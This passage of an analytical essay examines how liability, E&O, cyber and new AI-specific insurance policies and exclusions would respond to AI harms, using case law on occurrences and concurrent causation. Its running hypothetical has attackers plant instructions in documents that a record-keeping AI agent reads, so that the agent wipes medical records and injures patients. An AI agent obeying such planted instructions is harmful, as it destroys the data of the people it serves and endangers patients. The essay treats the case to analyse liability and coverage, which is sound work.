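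The deployers' claims for their lost records would therefore usually fall outside the software company's general liability policy. A hospital might argue that it had lost the use of tangible property because it couldn't operate its scanners without the records. The data exclusion would probably still apply, because the loss of use arose from lost data. An older exclusion for "impaired property" might apply too. It bars many claims for undamaged equipment that can't be used because the policyholder's product is defective.

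The patients, however, have suffered bodily injury, and the data exclusion in the 2013 edition of the ISO form does not apply to damages for bodily injury. The policy could therefore cover a patient's lawsuit over a wrong prescription but not her hospital's lawsuit over the missing file, even though the same deletion caused both.

Technology E&O insurance, by contrast, covers customers' financial losses from faulty software or services, generally without requiring an accident, but it usually excludes bodily injury and property damage. A company that holds both policies may therefore have no coverage under either if a court finds that a patient's injury was not an accident. The gap could be wider for chatbot companies because, according to Barnes & Thornburg, the bodily injury exclusion in E&O policies typically extends to emotional distress.

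The deployers' own cyber policies may be more useful to them. Whether a property policy would pay depends on its wording. Many, unlike Merck's, require "direct physical loss or damage" without specifying whether this includes damage to data. Courts have had to decide whether it does, as Robins Kaplan's *Emerging Law on Electronic Data Insurance* describes.

### Exclusions that are older than AI

Some exclusions apply to a particular kind of disaster, whatever caused it. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. A policy that does not mention AI can therefore still exclude many of the worst harms AI might cause.

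American insurers have excluded most nuclear accidents from ordinary liability policies since the late 1950s, when specialist insurance pools took over the cover for power plants. If an AI system caused a reactor accident, the model provider's general liability insurer would rely on this exclusion to refuse the claim. Victims in the United States would still have a source of compensation, because federal law extends the plant operator's financial protection to other companies that are liable. A clause that London marine insurers commonly use also excludes losses from chemical and biological weapons, so a policy containing it would not cover losses from such a weapon if someone used a model to help make it.

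Cyber policies commonly exclude losses from a failure of the electricity supply, telecommunications or core internet services outside the policyholder's control. One long power cut could produce claims from nearly every customer an insurer has, and the insurer can't reduce that risk by choosing its customers carefully. If an AI-assisted attack shut down a regional grid, cyber policies probably wouldn't cover the income that businesses lost in the blackout.

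The infrastructure exclusion probably wouldn't apply to the deletions, since the model and the network kept running. But if the provider then took the model offline for a week to repair it and thousands of businesses lost income, an insurer might argue that a model so many companies depend on is infrastructure. Courts interpret exclusions narrowly, and older definitions tend to list utilities and telecommunications networks, not AI companies, so the insurer would have a difficult case unless its wording were broader. The war exclusion is a separate problem, because a government has linked the attackers to a foreign state.

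### One occurrence or 2,000?

If the claim gets past these obstacles, the number of occurrences affects how much the insurer owes. Most American courts count causes, so one cause is one occurrence however many people it harms. A minority count effects and treat each victim's loss as a separate occurrence. The English Court of Appeal took a similar approach in *South Staffordshire Tramways v Sickness and Accident Assurance Association* (1891), after a tram overturned and injured about forty passengers. The policy had a limit for "any one accident", and the court held that each injured passenger had suffered a separate accident.

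A court that counts causes may still find more than one occurrence, because it must choose which cause to count. In *Michigan Chemical v. American Home Assurance* (1984), a company shipped a toxic fire retardant in place of a livestock feed supplement, and farmers lost thousands of animals. A federal appeals court counted the mistaken shipments, not the farmers. In *Maurice Pincoffs v. St. Paul Fire & Marine* (1971), an importer sold contaminated birdseed to eight dealers. Another federal appeals court counted eight occurrences, one for each sale, although all the seed was contaminated before the importer sold it.

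Both cases suggest a single occurrence for the model provider, which supplied one flawed update to one software company. The number of occurrences for the software company is less certain. If a court followed the birdseed case, the company's sales to 2,000 deployers could be 2,000 occurrences. A court that looked for the underlying mistake might find only one, the decision to let the agent delete records.

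The policy's wording can override either approach, as the World Trade Center litigation showed. Companies controlled by the developer Larry Silverstein had leased the complex less than two months before the attacks of September 11, 2001. They had arranged about $3.5 billion of property insurance per occurrence, so they could recover up to twice as much if the two planes counted as two occurrences. Most of the insurers had not yet issued final policies, so the courts first had to establish which wording each had accepted.

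One form treated all losses from "one cause or to one series of similar causes" as a single occurrence. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that the attacks were one occurrence under that definition. Silverstein's own broker had supplied the form, so he could not expect the court to read it against the insurers. The insurer Travelers used a form that did not define "occurrence", and the court left the word's meaning to a jury. In 2004 a jury found that the attacks were two occurrences for nine insurers, including Travelers. After further litigation and settlements, Silverstein's side recovered about $4.6 billion.

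English policies raise a similar question when they group losses by "event" or by "originating cause". In *Axa Reinsurance v Field* (1996), Lord Mustill explained that an event happens at a particular time and place and in a particular way, while a cause is much looser. The deletions could easily have one originating cause, such as the update, but it would be harder to call them one event if they happened at 2,000 organisations over several days.

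Suppose the software company's technology E&O policy has limits of $10 million per occurrence and $25 million in total. Ignoring any retention, and assuming that the policy covers the deployers' claims, it would pay the following:

| | One occurrence | 2,000 occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Total payment | $10 million | $25 million |
| Share of the $20 billion loss | 0.05% | 0.125% |
| Average per deployer | $5,000 | $12,500 |

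With 2,000 occurrences, each deployer's $10 million loss fits within the limit for one occurrence, but the third claim exhausts the $25 million total. If the insurer paid claims in the order they were settled, the first two deployers would receive $10 million each, the third would receive $5 million, and the other 1,997 would get nothing. Many E&O policies also count defence costs towards the limit. Under such a policy, the software company's lawyers could use up the $25 million by spending an average of $12,500 on each deployer's claim.

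If the liability cap in the software company's contract with the deployers is enforceable, the company owes them at most $200 million. A $25 million payment from its insurer would then cover one eighth of what the company owes, but still only one eighth of one percent of what the deployers lost. Even if the software company won every argument about causation, its policy would pay no more than $25 million.

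## What do the new AI exclusions remove, and what do the new AI policies put back?

An American insurer can now end silent AI cover by attaching a short standard form to a policy. In January 2026, ISO, which writes the industry's standard forms, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces the wording of all three:

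| Form | Policy it changes | Harms it removes from cover |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Product liability, where a business buys it separately | Bodily injury and property damage |

Insurers use the term "personal and advertising injury" for a group of wrongs that includes defamation, some invasions of privacy and copyright infringement in advertisements. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions a $110 million defamation claim against Google over its AI search summaries. CG 40 48 would remove cover for a claim like that but not for a patient's injury. CG 40 47 would remove cover for both.

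The loss of cover for injuries is the bigger change. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business policy. According to CSIS, the association found cover available in only 13 of the 112 combinations and limited cover in another nine. Injury and property damage from defective AI were among the few losses that general and product liability policies still covered, and CG 40 47 and CG 35 08 exclude those losses.

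All three forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and can "create content or responses". A system with that ability meets the definition even if nothing it generated caused the harm. The record-keeping agent in the deletion case therefore qualifies because its model can write text, even though it injured patients by deleting records. The word "responses" might also bring in systems that few people would call generative. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of an AI vision system on a production line that passes a run of defective goods. The system produces no text or images, but an insurer could argue that each pass or fail is a response.

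According to PropertyCasualty360, ISO's general liability policies were never meant to cover AI risks, and the new exclusions make that clear. The article also concedes that adding an exclusion will generally reduce cover, because nothing specifically excluded AI before. Policyholders can use that concession in disputes over older policies. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, written by lawyers who act for policyholders, notes that courts sometimes treat a new exclusion as evidence that the previous wording covered more.

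Older policies will matter for years, since most general liability insurance covers injuries that happen during the policy period, even if the victim sues much later. If a patient was hurt in 2024, the 2024 policy would apply. E&O and D&O policies usually cover claims made during the policy period instead, so an exclusion the insurer adds at renewal can remove cover for a mistake the company has already made.

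### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

The American insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader clause for its E&O, D&O and fiduciary liability policies. (Fiduciary liability insurance covers claims that a company mismanaged its employees' benefit plans.) The clause removes cover for claims based on, arising out of or attributable to anyone's "actual or alleged" use or development of AI. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints the full text, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the form as PC 51380.

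The clause can apply even if the policyholder never used AI. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write a convincing email, and an accountant is fooled into sending the criminal a client's money. The client sues the accountant. The accountant's firm may not use AI, but the clause expressly lists a failure to detect content that someone else made with AI.

Other parts of the clause concern what a company says about AI. They exclude claims that managers misdescribed their AI products or misjudged AI's threat to their business, the sort of claims that shareholders bring and D&O policies cover. The clause also excludes breaches of AI regulations, promises made by a customer service chatbot, and the cost of responding to a regulator's demand to investigate AI risks.

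Berkley's definition of AI includes any machine-based system, generative or not, that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Reuters (2025) points out that a statistical model might qualify. Businesses have used such models for decades for tasks such as setting prices and deciding who gets a loan.

In the deletion case, the standard forms and Berkley's clause would hurt different claimants. General liability policies already exclude most claims for lost data, so CG 40 47 would change little for the deployers and would mainly remove cover for the patients' injuries. Berkley's clause would remove the deployers' financial claims from the software company's technology E&O policy, the policy most likely to have covered them. A software company with both exclusions could have no liability cover for either group's claims. Fenwick's *The End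 of ‘Silent AI’?* calls this "gap risk" and attributes it to insurers narrowing each kind of policy independently.

Some insurers have chosen wording between these two. Hamilton Insurance Group's exclusion applies only to generative AI, but it excludes claims "in any way involving" its use, according to Policyholder Pulse. It lists examples of generative AI, including Google's since-renamed Bard, but is not limited to them. Insurers of architects and engineers have added exclusions for drawings, specifications and code that AI produces. Leung and colleagues report that Berkley has also filed a separate AI exclusion for general liability and other policies.

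### How widely insurers use the exclusions

State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to The Information's April 2026 exclusive, *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage*. This is the most often quoted statistic about these exclusions. CSIS specifies that the requests came from subsidiaries of large insurers, and PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most.

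The figure is a share of requests, not the share of policies that now exclude AI. American states require many insurers to file new policy wording before they use it, and an insurer may file just to have the option. AIG, for instance, filed an exclusion and said it had no current plans to use it. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026, which suggests strong interest. State filings also miss part of the market, because "surplus lines" insurers, which specialise in unusual risks, generally don't need approval for their wording.

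There is less evidence about how widely the exclusions are used. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August, and no replacement product from "admitted" insurers, whose forms the states regulate. The headline of Rosanes's September article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, gives a similar estimate. A few thousand policies is a small number in a country with millions of businesses. But it could rise quickly, because ISO's forms underlie roughly 82 percent of American property and casualty policies, according to an estimate that PYMNTS cites.

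Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write the three forms. He said he did not yet know how many insurers were adopting them, Carrier Management reported in July. He argued that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse to insure some customers at all. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, said in the same article that she expected insurers to adopt the forms quickly. But she said competition might restrain them, since customers who use AI everywhere will not want a policy that excludes it.

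Brokers have begun to object to broad AI exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the large broker Marsh, warned that they could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Some British insurers are instead adding wording that expressly covers AI (Law360, *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*). The London-based insurer CFC, for example, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026, according to CSIS.

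### How far "arising out of" reaches

All three ISO forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, and Berkley's clause uses the same phrase alongside others. Many American courts read the phrase as requiring only some causal connection. In *Utica National Insurance v. American Indemnity* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court took it to mean that the harm would not have happened without the excluded thing, and required a closer link for an exclusion that said "due to". California courts have required only a minimal causal connection or an incidental relationship. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* accordingly warns clients that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor.

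Other courts read the phrase more narrowly in exclusions than in insuring clauses. In *McPherson v. Michigan Mutual Insurance* (1993), the South Carolina Supreme Court held that the phrase means "caused by" when it appears in an exclusion. Policyholder Pulse observes that courts have also found coverage where the injury could have happened independently of the excluded conduct.

In the deletion case, the two readings probably lead to the same result for the model provider. AI is the provider's product and the patients allege that it malfunctioned, so CG 40 47 would remove cover in both South Carolina and Texas unless the provider could persuade a court that the attackers alone caused the injuries.

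For a hospital, AI was only a tool. Suppose a doctor gives a patient penicillin without asking about allergies, and the record that would have warned him has been wiped. The hospital's professional liability policy would normally cover the patient's claim, but suppose the insurer has copied the ISO wording into it. The exclusion applies under the Texas test because the doctor would not have prescribed the drug if he had seen the record. In South Carolina, the hospital could argue that the doctor's failure to ask caused the injury, just as it would have if a flood had destroyed a paper file. The narrow reading gives the hospital a real chance of cover, though the insurer could reply that the missing record was also a cause.

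Whether an AI exclusion applies to the software company is less clear. Its product is an AI agent, but the patients may accuse the company of giving a program permission to delete records, a mistake a programmer could also make in software without AI. Under a "caused by" test, the company might therefore keep its cover. The insurer would answer that the permission was dangerous mainly because an AI model could be manipulated into using it.

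The broad reading also becomes harder to defend as AI spreads through ordinary business. For example, a visitor might slip on a wet hospital floor in a week when an AI tool drew up the cleaners' schedule. Under a but-for test, the insurer would have to show that a different schedule would have left the floor dry. If an incidental relationship is enough, the insurer might only have to show that the tool wrote the schedule. In *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, Jones Day expects insurers to refuse some claims in which AI played only an incidental part. The firm, which advises policyholders, suggests negotiating an exemption for incidental use or deleting "arising out of".

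If negotiation fails, a policyholder can argue that the exclusion makes its cover illusory. Courts have often refused to read an exclusion so broadly that it removes the cover a customer paid for. According to Policyholder Pulse, this argument may be strongest for technology companies whose main business depends on AI. The argument looks stronger against Berkley's clause than against ISO's. An AI company whose general liability policy contains ISO's CG 40 47 is still covered if a visitor trips over a cable in its office, so the policy still has value. If the same company buys E&O insurance for its AI services and the policy excludes every claim about AI, it is hard to see what the policy would still cover.

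### Suits that mix AI with other allegations

Many lawsuits will combine allegations about AI with other allegations. The injured patient might allege that the agent deleted her allergy record and that a nurse ignored her allergy bracelet. Because the insurer's duty to defend extends to the entire suit, the claim about the nurse may require the insurer to defend the hospital against both claims, even if the exclusion removes coverage for the one about the record.

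Berkley tries to make this harder by extending its exclusion to "alleged" uses of AI. CSIS concludes that the insurer can invoke the exclusion if a plaintiff merely asserts that AI was involved, however weakly. This slightly overstates the clause, which still requires the claim to be based on, arise out of or be attributable to the alleged use. A passing remark in the complaint that an AI tool had scheduled the nurse's shift would not obviously meet that test.

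An insurer that defends a lawsuit may still not cover all the damages. If the patient wins on both allegations, the insurer will say that it owes only the share of the damages that comes from the bracelet, and that share may be unclear if the jury awards a single figure. Many D&O policies contain no duty to defend, and under those the insurer and the policyholder often have to divide the legal costs between covered and uncovered claims as well.

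Plaintiffs who want an insurer's money therefore have a reason to leave AI out of their complaints. A patient suing her hospital could describe lost records and a careless nurse without mentioning the AI agent. She couldn't do this if she sued the model provider, because its only connection with her is its model.

No court appears to have ruled on an AI exclusion as of early December 2026, so these arguments remain untested. In July, McMullin said in Carrier Management that there had been no bellwether case, and she suggested that D&O and E&O policies might produce the first disputes. Law360's *3 Top CGL Rulings From The First Half Of 2026* covers general liability decisions on social media addiction, sex trafficking and pollution. The lack of rulings is unsurprising because the ISO forms only began to appear in policies this year, and someone has to be hurt and sue, and an insurer has to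 refuse the claim, before a court can rule on an exclusion.

### What the new AI policies cover

A few companies sell affirmative AI cover. The oldest product is aiSure, which the German reinsurer Munich Re has offered since 2018. It is closer to a product guarantee than to ordinary liability insurance. The seller of an AI system promises its customers a level of performance, and Munich Re pays if the system falls short. A common cause is "drift", in which a model becomes less accurate because the world no longer resembles its training data. According to Leung and colleagues, Munich Re caps its payout under each guarantee and charges more as usage grows. In the deletion case, aiSure would pay only if the software company had guaranteed the agent's performance and the deletions broke that guarantee.

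The newer products look more like liability insurance. Most come from agencies that design and sell policies while other insurers, often at Lloyd's, put up the money:

- Armilla launched its policy in April 2025 and covers losses from model errors and failures of AI agents. It raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026.
- AIUC, the company behind *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, emerged in July 2025. It offers up to $50 million for agents' false statements, copyright infringement and data leaks, and ties the cover to an audit against its own standard.
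- Testudo began selling AI liability insurance to mid-sized businesses in January 2026.
- HSB, a Munich Re subsidiary, launched a policy for small businesses in March 2026.

PYMNTS reports that standalone AI policies have limits between $2 million and $50 million and cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Suppose the software company had bought $50 million of AI cover on top of its technology E&O policy, which pays at most $25 million. If its contracts cap what it owes the deployers at $200 million and both policies pay in full, insurance covers $75 million of the $200 million. If the E&O policy contained Berkley's exclusion, only the AI policy would pay, and insurance would cover $50 million, or a quarter of what the company owes.

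Other insurers add AI wording to existing cyber policies, usually for a short list of risks. In December 2025, the American insurer Coalition announced an addition that covers the cost of responding to deepfakes. If a fake video of an executive persuades an employee to send money to a thief, the addition may pay for the response, but recovering the money still depends on the terms of the company's crime insurance. AXA XL has an addition to its cyber coverage for businesses that build their own generative models. It covers infringement of usage rights, violations of AI regulations, and data poisoning (contamination of the data used to train a model).

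An endorsement like AXA XL's would fit the deletions poorly, because planted instructions act on a model after its training. The deployers would have to rely on the rest of their cyber policies, where coverage often depends on "unauthorized access" to a computer system. Leung and colleagues use prompt injection as an example of an attack that may or may not qualify. The attackers in the deletion case put text in documents that the agent had permission to read, and never logged in to anything. An insurer might say that nobody gained access without authority, while a hospital would say that the attackers took control of an agent they had no right to command.

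Fenwick considers cyber policies the most stable source of AI cover for now, but warns that wording that names specific AI risks may limit cover to those risks. Insurers can also reduce cyber cover less visibly, by capping AI payouts at a small part of the policy's limit. CSIS describes these "sub-limits" as the second main way insurers are retreating from AI, after exclusions. A hospital with a $10 million cyber policy and a $500,000 sub-limit for AI would have cover for the deletions but would still bear 95 percent of the cost.

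### Mapping the market

Leung and colleagues have made the most detailed comparison of the new policies and exclusions. They listed 55 threats, including prompt injection, drift and deepfake fraud, and 26 insurance items: 14 products and endorsements that cover AI, six older kinds of policy, and six exclusions or groups of exclusions. For each of the 1,430 pairs, three coders separately judged whether the item covers the threat, excludes it, leaves the matter unclear or takes no public position. AI models helped find and check sources, but people made the final decisions. When the coders could not agree, they chose the more cautious answer.

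Most pairs were irrelevant or had too little evidence. Of the 461 in which an insurer took a position, 53 percent were affirmative, 28 percent were unclear and 20 percent were exclusions. The researchers treat their count of affirmative cover as an upper bound. The study relied on public material such as product pages and regulatory filings, and it counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing named it, even though the contract might contain conditions that defeat the claim. The percentages therefore don't show what share of AI losses insurers would pay.

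Berkley's form excludes 39 of the 55 threats by the paper's count, and the ISO forms exclude three. Part of this gap is real, because Berkley's definition of AI is wider and its form applies to E&O and D&O policies, which cover many more kinds of financial loss than general liability does. But the coders counted only threats that the ISO wording directly captures. The paper acknowledges that a broad reading of "arising out of" would add many more, and a court in Texas could easily adopt that reading.

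Insurers' interest in a threat also seems to depend little on how often it causes incidents. In a companion study, the researchers matched their list to 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products covered drift, which had caused none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Public records probably undercount drift, since a company has no reason to announce that its model is slowly getting worse. Even so, the mismatch suggests that insurers favour risks they can define and measure over those that worry their customers most.

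### The developers' own insurance

The companies that build the most advanced models are badly underinsured for the claims they face. OpenAI has bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, according to Financial Times reporting cited by CSIS. The full amount would cover 1.5 percent of the $20 billion deletion loss. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that the industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for the model providers, which means insurers and reinsurers will not commit enough capital to the risk. A single large company can buy billions of dollars of cover in established fields such as property insurance.

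Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a "captive", a subsidiary that insures its parent. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some cyber and platform risks. A captive can bring in some outside money by buying reinsurance, but otherwise the parent is still paying its own losses. A patient who wins a large judgment against the model provider is therefore little better off than if the provider had no insurance.

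These limits also affect the provider's customers, who can recover little from the provider under their contracts and may turn to their own AI insurance. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures of upstream model providers from such policies for now, because one failure could produce claims from thousands of policyholders. Their recommendation doesn't show how many policies already contain the exclusion. Leung and colleagues found no publicly offered product that covers an insurer's combined losses from such a failure, and they expect exclusions for provider failures to be among the market's next steps.

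If the software company's AI policy contained such an exclusion, the insurer would blame the deletions on the provider's update. The company would have to point to a cause the policy covers, such as its own decision to let the agent delete records. It would then be stressing to its insurer a mistake it was playing down in the patients' lawsuits.

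## Which cause counts when an insured cause and an excluded cause combine?

Suppose one of the hospitals has first-party insurance for its own $10 million loss, the software company has liability insurance, and both policies cover software errors but exclude hostile acts. Suppose too that the provider's flawed update and the software company's decision to let the agent delete records count as software errors, and that the attackers' planted instructions count as a hostile act. The deletions then had two insured causes and one excluded cause, and would not have happened if any of the three had been missing.

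Lawyers use the term "concurrent causes" for causes that combine to produce one loss. American and English courts have developed several rules for them, mostly in disputes over houses, ships and fires, and none of the leading cases concerned AI. An insurer can try to write its own rule into the policy with an anti-concurrent causation clause, which excludes a loss if an excluded cause contributed to it at all. The two policies here have no such clause and exclude losses "caused by" hostile acts.

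### The predominant cause

In most American states, courts attribute a property loss to its "efficient proximate cause", meaning the most important one. The insurer pays for the whole loss if the policy covers that cause and nothing if the policy excludes it.

In *Garvey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court of California explained how the rule works for property insurance. In 1978 the Garveys noticed that an addition to their house was pulling away from the main building. Their "all risk" policy covered any physical loss it did not exclude. It excluded earth movement but not careless building work, and the experts disagreed about which had caused the damage. The trial judge ruled that the insurer had to pay because careless building work was one of the causes. A jury then awarded the Garveys $47,000, plus $1 million in punitive damages.

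The Supreme Court held that a jury should have decided which cause predominated. It reasoned that a policyholder can find an insured cause in almost any chain of events, so the trial judge's approach would turn an "all risk" policy into an "all loss" policy.

But a policy can cover a loss that would not have happened without an excluded cause. A California statute appears to rule out coverage for such losses, but in *Sabella v. Wisler* (1963) the same court refused to read it literally. A builder had carelessly installed a sewer pipe, which broke and soaked the ground until the house began to sink. The policy excluded sinking ground, but the owners could recover because the bad pipe had started the sinking.

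*Sabella* described the efficient cause both as the one that sets the others in motion and as the predominating one. In *Garvey* the court preferred "predominating", because people might take a "moving" cause to mean whatever triggered the loss. The planted instructions triggered the deletions, so a trigger test would favour the hospital's insurer. Under a predominance test, the hospital can argue that the main problem was a model that obeyed instructions in a stranger's document and wiped medical records. The insurer would reply that the hospital lost its records because somebody set out to destroy them.

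A California jury could reasonably accept either argument. In *State Farm Fire & Casualty Co. v. Von Der Lieth* (1991), another homeowners' case, the Supreme Court of California upheld a jury's finding that other people's negligence was the efficient proximate cause. Juries can therefore attribute a loss to the negligence behind a physical event rather than to the event itself.

### The same rule in liability insurance

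Washington State also applies the efficient proximate cause rule to liability insurance. The leading case is the Washington Supreme Court's *Zhaoyun Xia v. ProBuilders Specialty Insurance Co.* (2017). Xia moved into a new house in 2006 and soon began to feel ill. A technician found that an incorrectly installed exhaust vent on the water heater was releasing carbon monoxide into a basement room. When she claimed against the company that had built the house, its insurer cited a pollution exclusion and refused to defend the company. Xia settled with the company for $2 million and took over its rights against the insurer.

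The court agreed that the carbon monoxide was pollution. But the careless installation, which the policy covered, came first and caused the events that followed. The insurer therefore owed coverage, and its refusal to defend was in bad faith. Washington's version of the rule gives more weight to sequence than California's does. If the "initial event" is an insured cause, later excluded events in the chain don't remove coverage.

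The insurer objected that all accidental pollution begins with someone's negligence, so its exclusion would never apply. The court replied that in two earlier cases, sealants gave off harmful fumes even when workers used them as intended, so the pollution itself was the first event in the chain. It added that insurers can still exclude specific kinds of negligence, such as careless water heater installation. But Miller Nash's *In Extraordinary Ruling, Washington Supreme Court Applies "Efficient Proximate Cause" Rule* warned that the decision might make most exclusions unenforceable. Justice Madsen, dissenting, thought the court was rewriting the bargain. The builder had wanted the cheapest policy that its lender and the permit office would accept, and had never asked for pollution cover.

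The insurer's objection is even stronger for software. Attackers usually succeed because a program has a flaw or someone has configured it badly, and the flaw nearly always exists before the attack. If a court treated every such flaw as the initial event, a policy for software errors would cover most hacking, even if it excluded hacking.

The software company's insurer could argue that its case differs from the water heater case. The bad vent physically produced the gas, but permission to delete records did not make anybody attack a hospital. This is a good argument, because the Washington rule requires the insured event to set the others in motion, not merely to come before them. The insurer would probably still have to pay for the company's defence, since the duty to defend is broader than the duty to pay damages. One justice in *Xia* found a duty to defend even though she thought the insurer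 did not have to pay the damages.

### Cover whenever an insured cause contributed

California uses a more generous rule for some liability claims, from the Supreme Court of California's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Partridge* (1973). Wayne Partridge had filed down the trigger of his pistol so that it would fire at a light touch. One night in 1969, he and two friends were shooting at jackrabbits from his moving car. He drove off the road after a rabbit and hit a bump. The pistol went off, and the bullet paralysed one of the friends, Vanida Neilson.

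Partridge's car insurance had a limit of $15,000. His homeowner's policy, with a limit of $25,000, covered his personal liability but excluded injuries "arising out of the use" of a vehicle. The court held that both policies had to pay. Filing the trigger was careless enough on its own to make Partridge liable, and the homeowner's policy would clearly have covered him if the gun had gone off while he was out walking. The court also reasoned that if he had lent the gun to a friend who then drove badly, the homeowner's insurer would have had to pay for Partridge's share of the blame. The judges saw no reason to reach a different result just because he had made both mistakes himself.

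In *Garvey* the court later limited this rule to liability cases in which independent acts of negligence combine to cause an injury. It reasoned that a liability insurer agrees to cover harm caused by the policyholder's fault, while a property insurer covers damage from particular events, such as fire or wind. California courts would therefore use different rules for the hospital and the software company, even though the same deletions caused both claims.

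The software company resembles Partridge in the version where he lends out his gun. It made the agent dangerous and the attackers triggered the harm, but the company is liable for its own carelessness regardless of what they did. The comparison is imperfect because the attackers acted deliberately, while *Garvey* refers to acts of negligence. The company's insurer could also use an argument from Justice Kaufman, who agreed with the result in *Garvey* but thought *Partridge* was badly reasoned. He pointed out that being liable and being insured are separate questions. If the person who filed the trigger had only car insurance and the driver had only a homeowner's policy, both would owe Neilson damages but neither would be covered.

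Kaufman's criticism is sound as a matter of contract, but it has not changed the law. The court followed *Partridge* again in a later dispute over pollution from a waste site, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *New California Supreme Court Decision Reaffirms Concurrent Proximate Cause Rule*.

Florida has applied a concurrent cause rule to property insurance. According to Justia's *Sebo v. American Home Assurance Co.* (2016), John Sebo bought a house in 2005, and rain leaked in through serious design and construction defects. Hurricane Wilma then damaged it further. His insurer denied most of the claim because the policy excluded some of the causes. The Florida Supreme Court ruled for Sebo. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Florida Supreme Court clarifies causation analysis for first party claims* explains that the judges thought the rain and the defects had combined in a way that left no identifiable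 efficient cause, and nothing in the policy ruled out cover in that situation.

A Florida hospital could say the same about the update and the planted instructions. But the Florida rule applies only when no efficient cause can be identified, so the insurer would first try to show that the attack was the efficient cause. The rule is also less certain to help the software company. *Sebo* concerned only a house, though National Law Review's *Florida Property Insurers Must Pay All Losses If Any Concurrent Cause Covered* presumed that courts would extend the rule to liability policies by analogy.

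### Dividing the loss

Under the rules described so far, the insurer pays for all of the loss or none of it. Texas courts instead require the policyholder to separate the insured damage from the rest. In *Lyons v. Millers Casualty Insurance Co.* (1993), a dispute over whether wind or a settling foundation had damaged a house, the Texas Supreme Court said the owner had to give the jury a reasonable basis for estimating the insured part. This works well enough if a hailstorm ruins half of a roof and old age has ruined the other half.

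It works badly for the deletions, because both causes contributed to the loss of every record. A Texas hospital could recover something only if the software error alone had deleted some of the records. If the hospital could prove from its logs that the agent had wiped a tenth of the records without reading any planted text, it might recover about $1 million. Without the logs, or if the attack was necessary for every deletion, it would probably recover nothing.

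The software company would also be in a weak position in Texas. The court in *Utica* explained that a liability insurer must pay if an insured event and an excluded event could each have caused the injury on its own, but that the exclusion applies if they caused it only in combination. In *Partridge*, it took both the light trigger and the bump to fire the gun, so the Texas test might have left Neilson with only the $15,000 from the car insurance.

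In the California pollution case, the insurers made an argument like the Texas one. They said that the state, the policyholder, could not prove which part of the damage came from the sudden overflows its policies covered. Farella Braun + Martel report that the court refused to rule for the insurers on this ground. If an insured cause makes a California policyholder liable for all of an indivisible injury, the claim doesn't fail just because the policyholder can't prove which part of the injury that cause produced.

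### England: the exclusion usually wins

English courts also look for the proximate cause, which need not be the last one. In *Leyland Shipping v Norwich Union* (1918), a German submarine torpedoed a ship, which reached a harbour and sank there three days later in the wind and waves. The House of Lords held that the torpedo was the proximate cause, so an exclusion for the consequences of hostilities applied.

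If an insured cause and an excluded cause are about equally effective in producing a loss, the insurer generally does not have to pay. The rule takes its name from *Wayne Tank and Pump Company Ltd v Employers Liability Assurance Corporation Ltd* (1974). Wayne Tank had installed equipment at a Plasticine factory to carry stearine, a waxy substance, through a heated plastic pipe. The trial report in Lloyd's Law Reports (1972) records that an employee switched on the heating and left it unattended. The pipe could not withstand the heat, and the factory burned down. The company's liability policy covered the employee's carelessness but excluded damage caused by the nature of the goods it had supplied. The Court of Appeal held that the insurer did not have to pay.

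The case supports the rule less strongly than its fame suggests. Song points out in *Revisiting Concurrent Causation and Principles in English Insurance Law* that two of the three judges thought the unsuitable pipe was the dominant cause. They discussed equal causes only in case they were wrong, and only Lord Justice Cairns clearly preferred to decide the case on that basis. Courts in Canada and New Zealand have declined to treat the rule as settled. In the Canadian case *Derksen v. 539938 Ontario Ltd* (2001), a steel plate flew off equipment that a worker was towing and killed a child in a school bus. The Supreme Court of Canada held that an exclusion for the use of vehicles did not remove cover for the worker's careless clean-up of a work site.

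Song's history is convincing, but it would not help the hospital in an English court today. The UK Supreme Court restated the rule in 2021, adding that the result always depends on the policy's wording. The Court of Appeal then applied the rule to much stranger facts in *The University of Exeter v Allianz Insurance PLC* (2023).

In 1942 a German aircraft dropped a 1,000-kilogram bomb on farmland outside Exeter, but it did not explode. Builders found it in 2021, about 200 metres from halls of residence that the university had built around 2012. An army team surrounded it with 400 tonnes of sand and tried to open its casing without setting off the explosive inside. The bomb exploded and damaged the halls. The university claimed for the damage and the cost of rehousing its students, but its policy excluded losses "occasioned by war".

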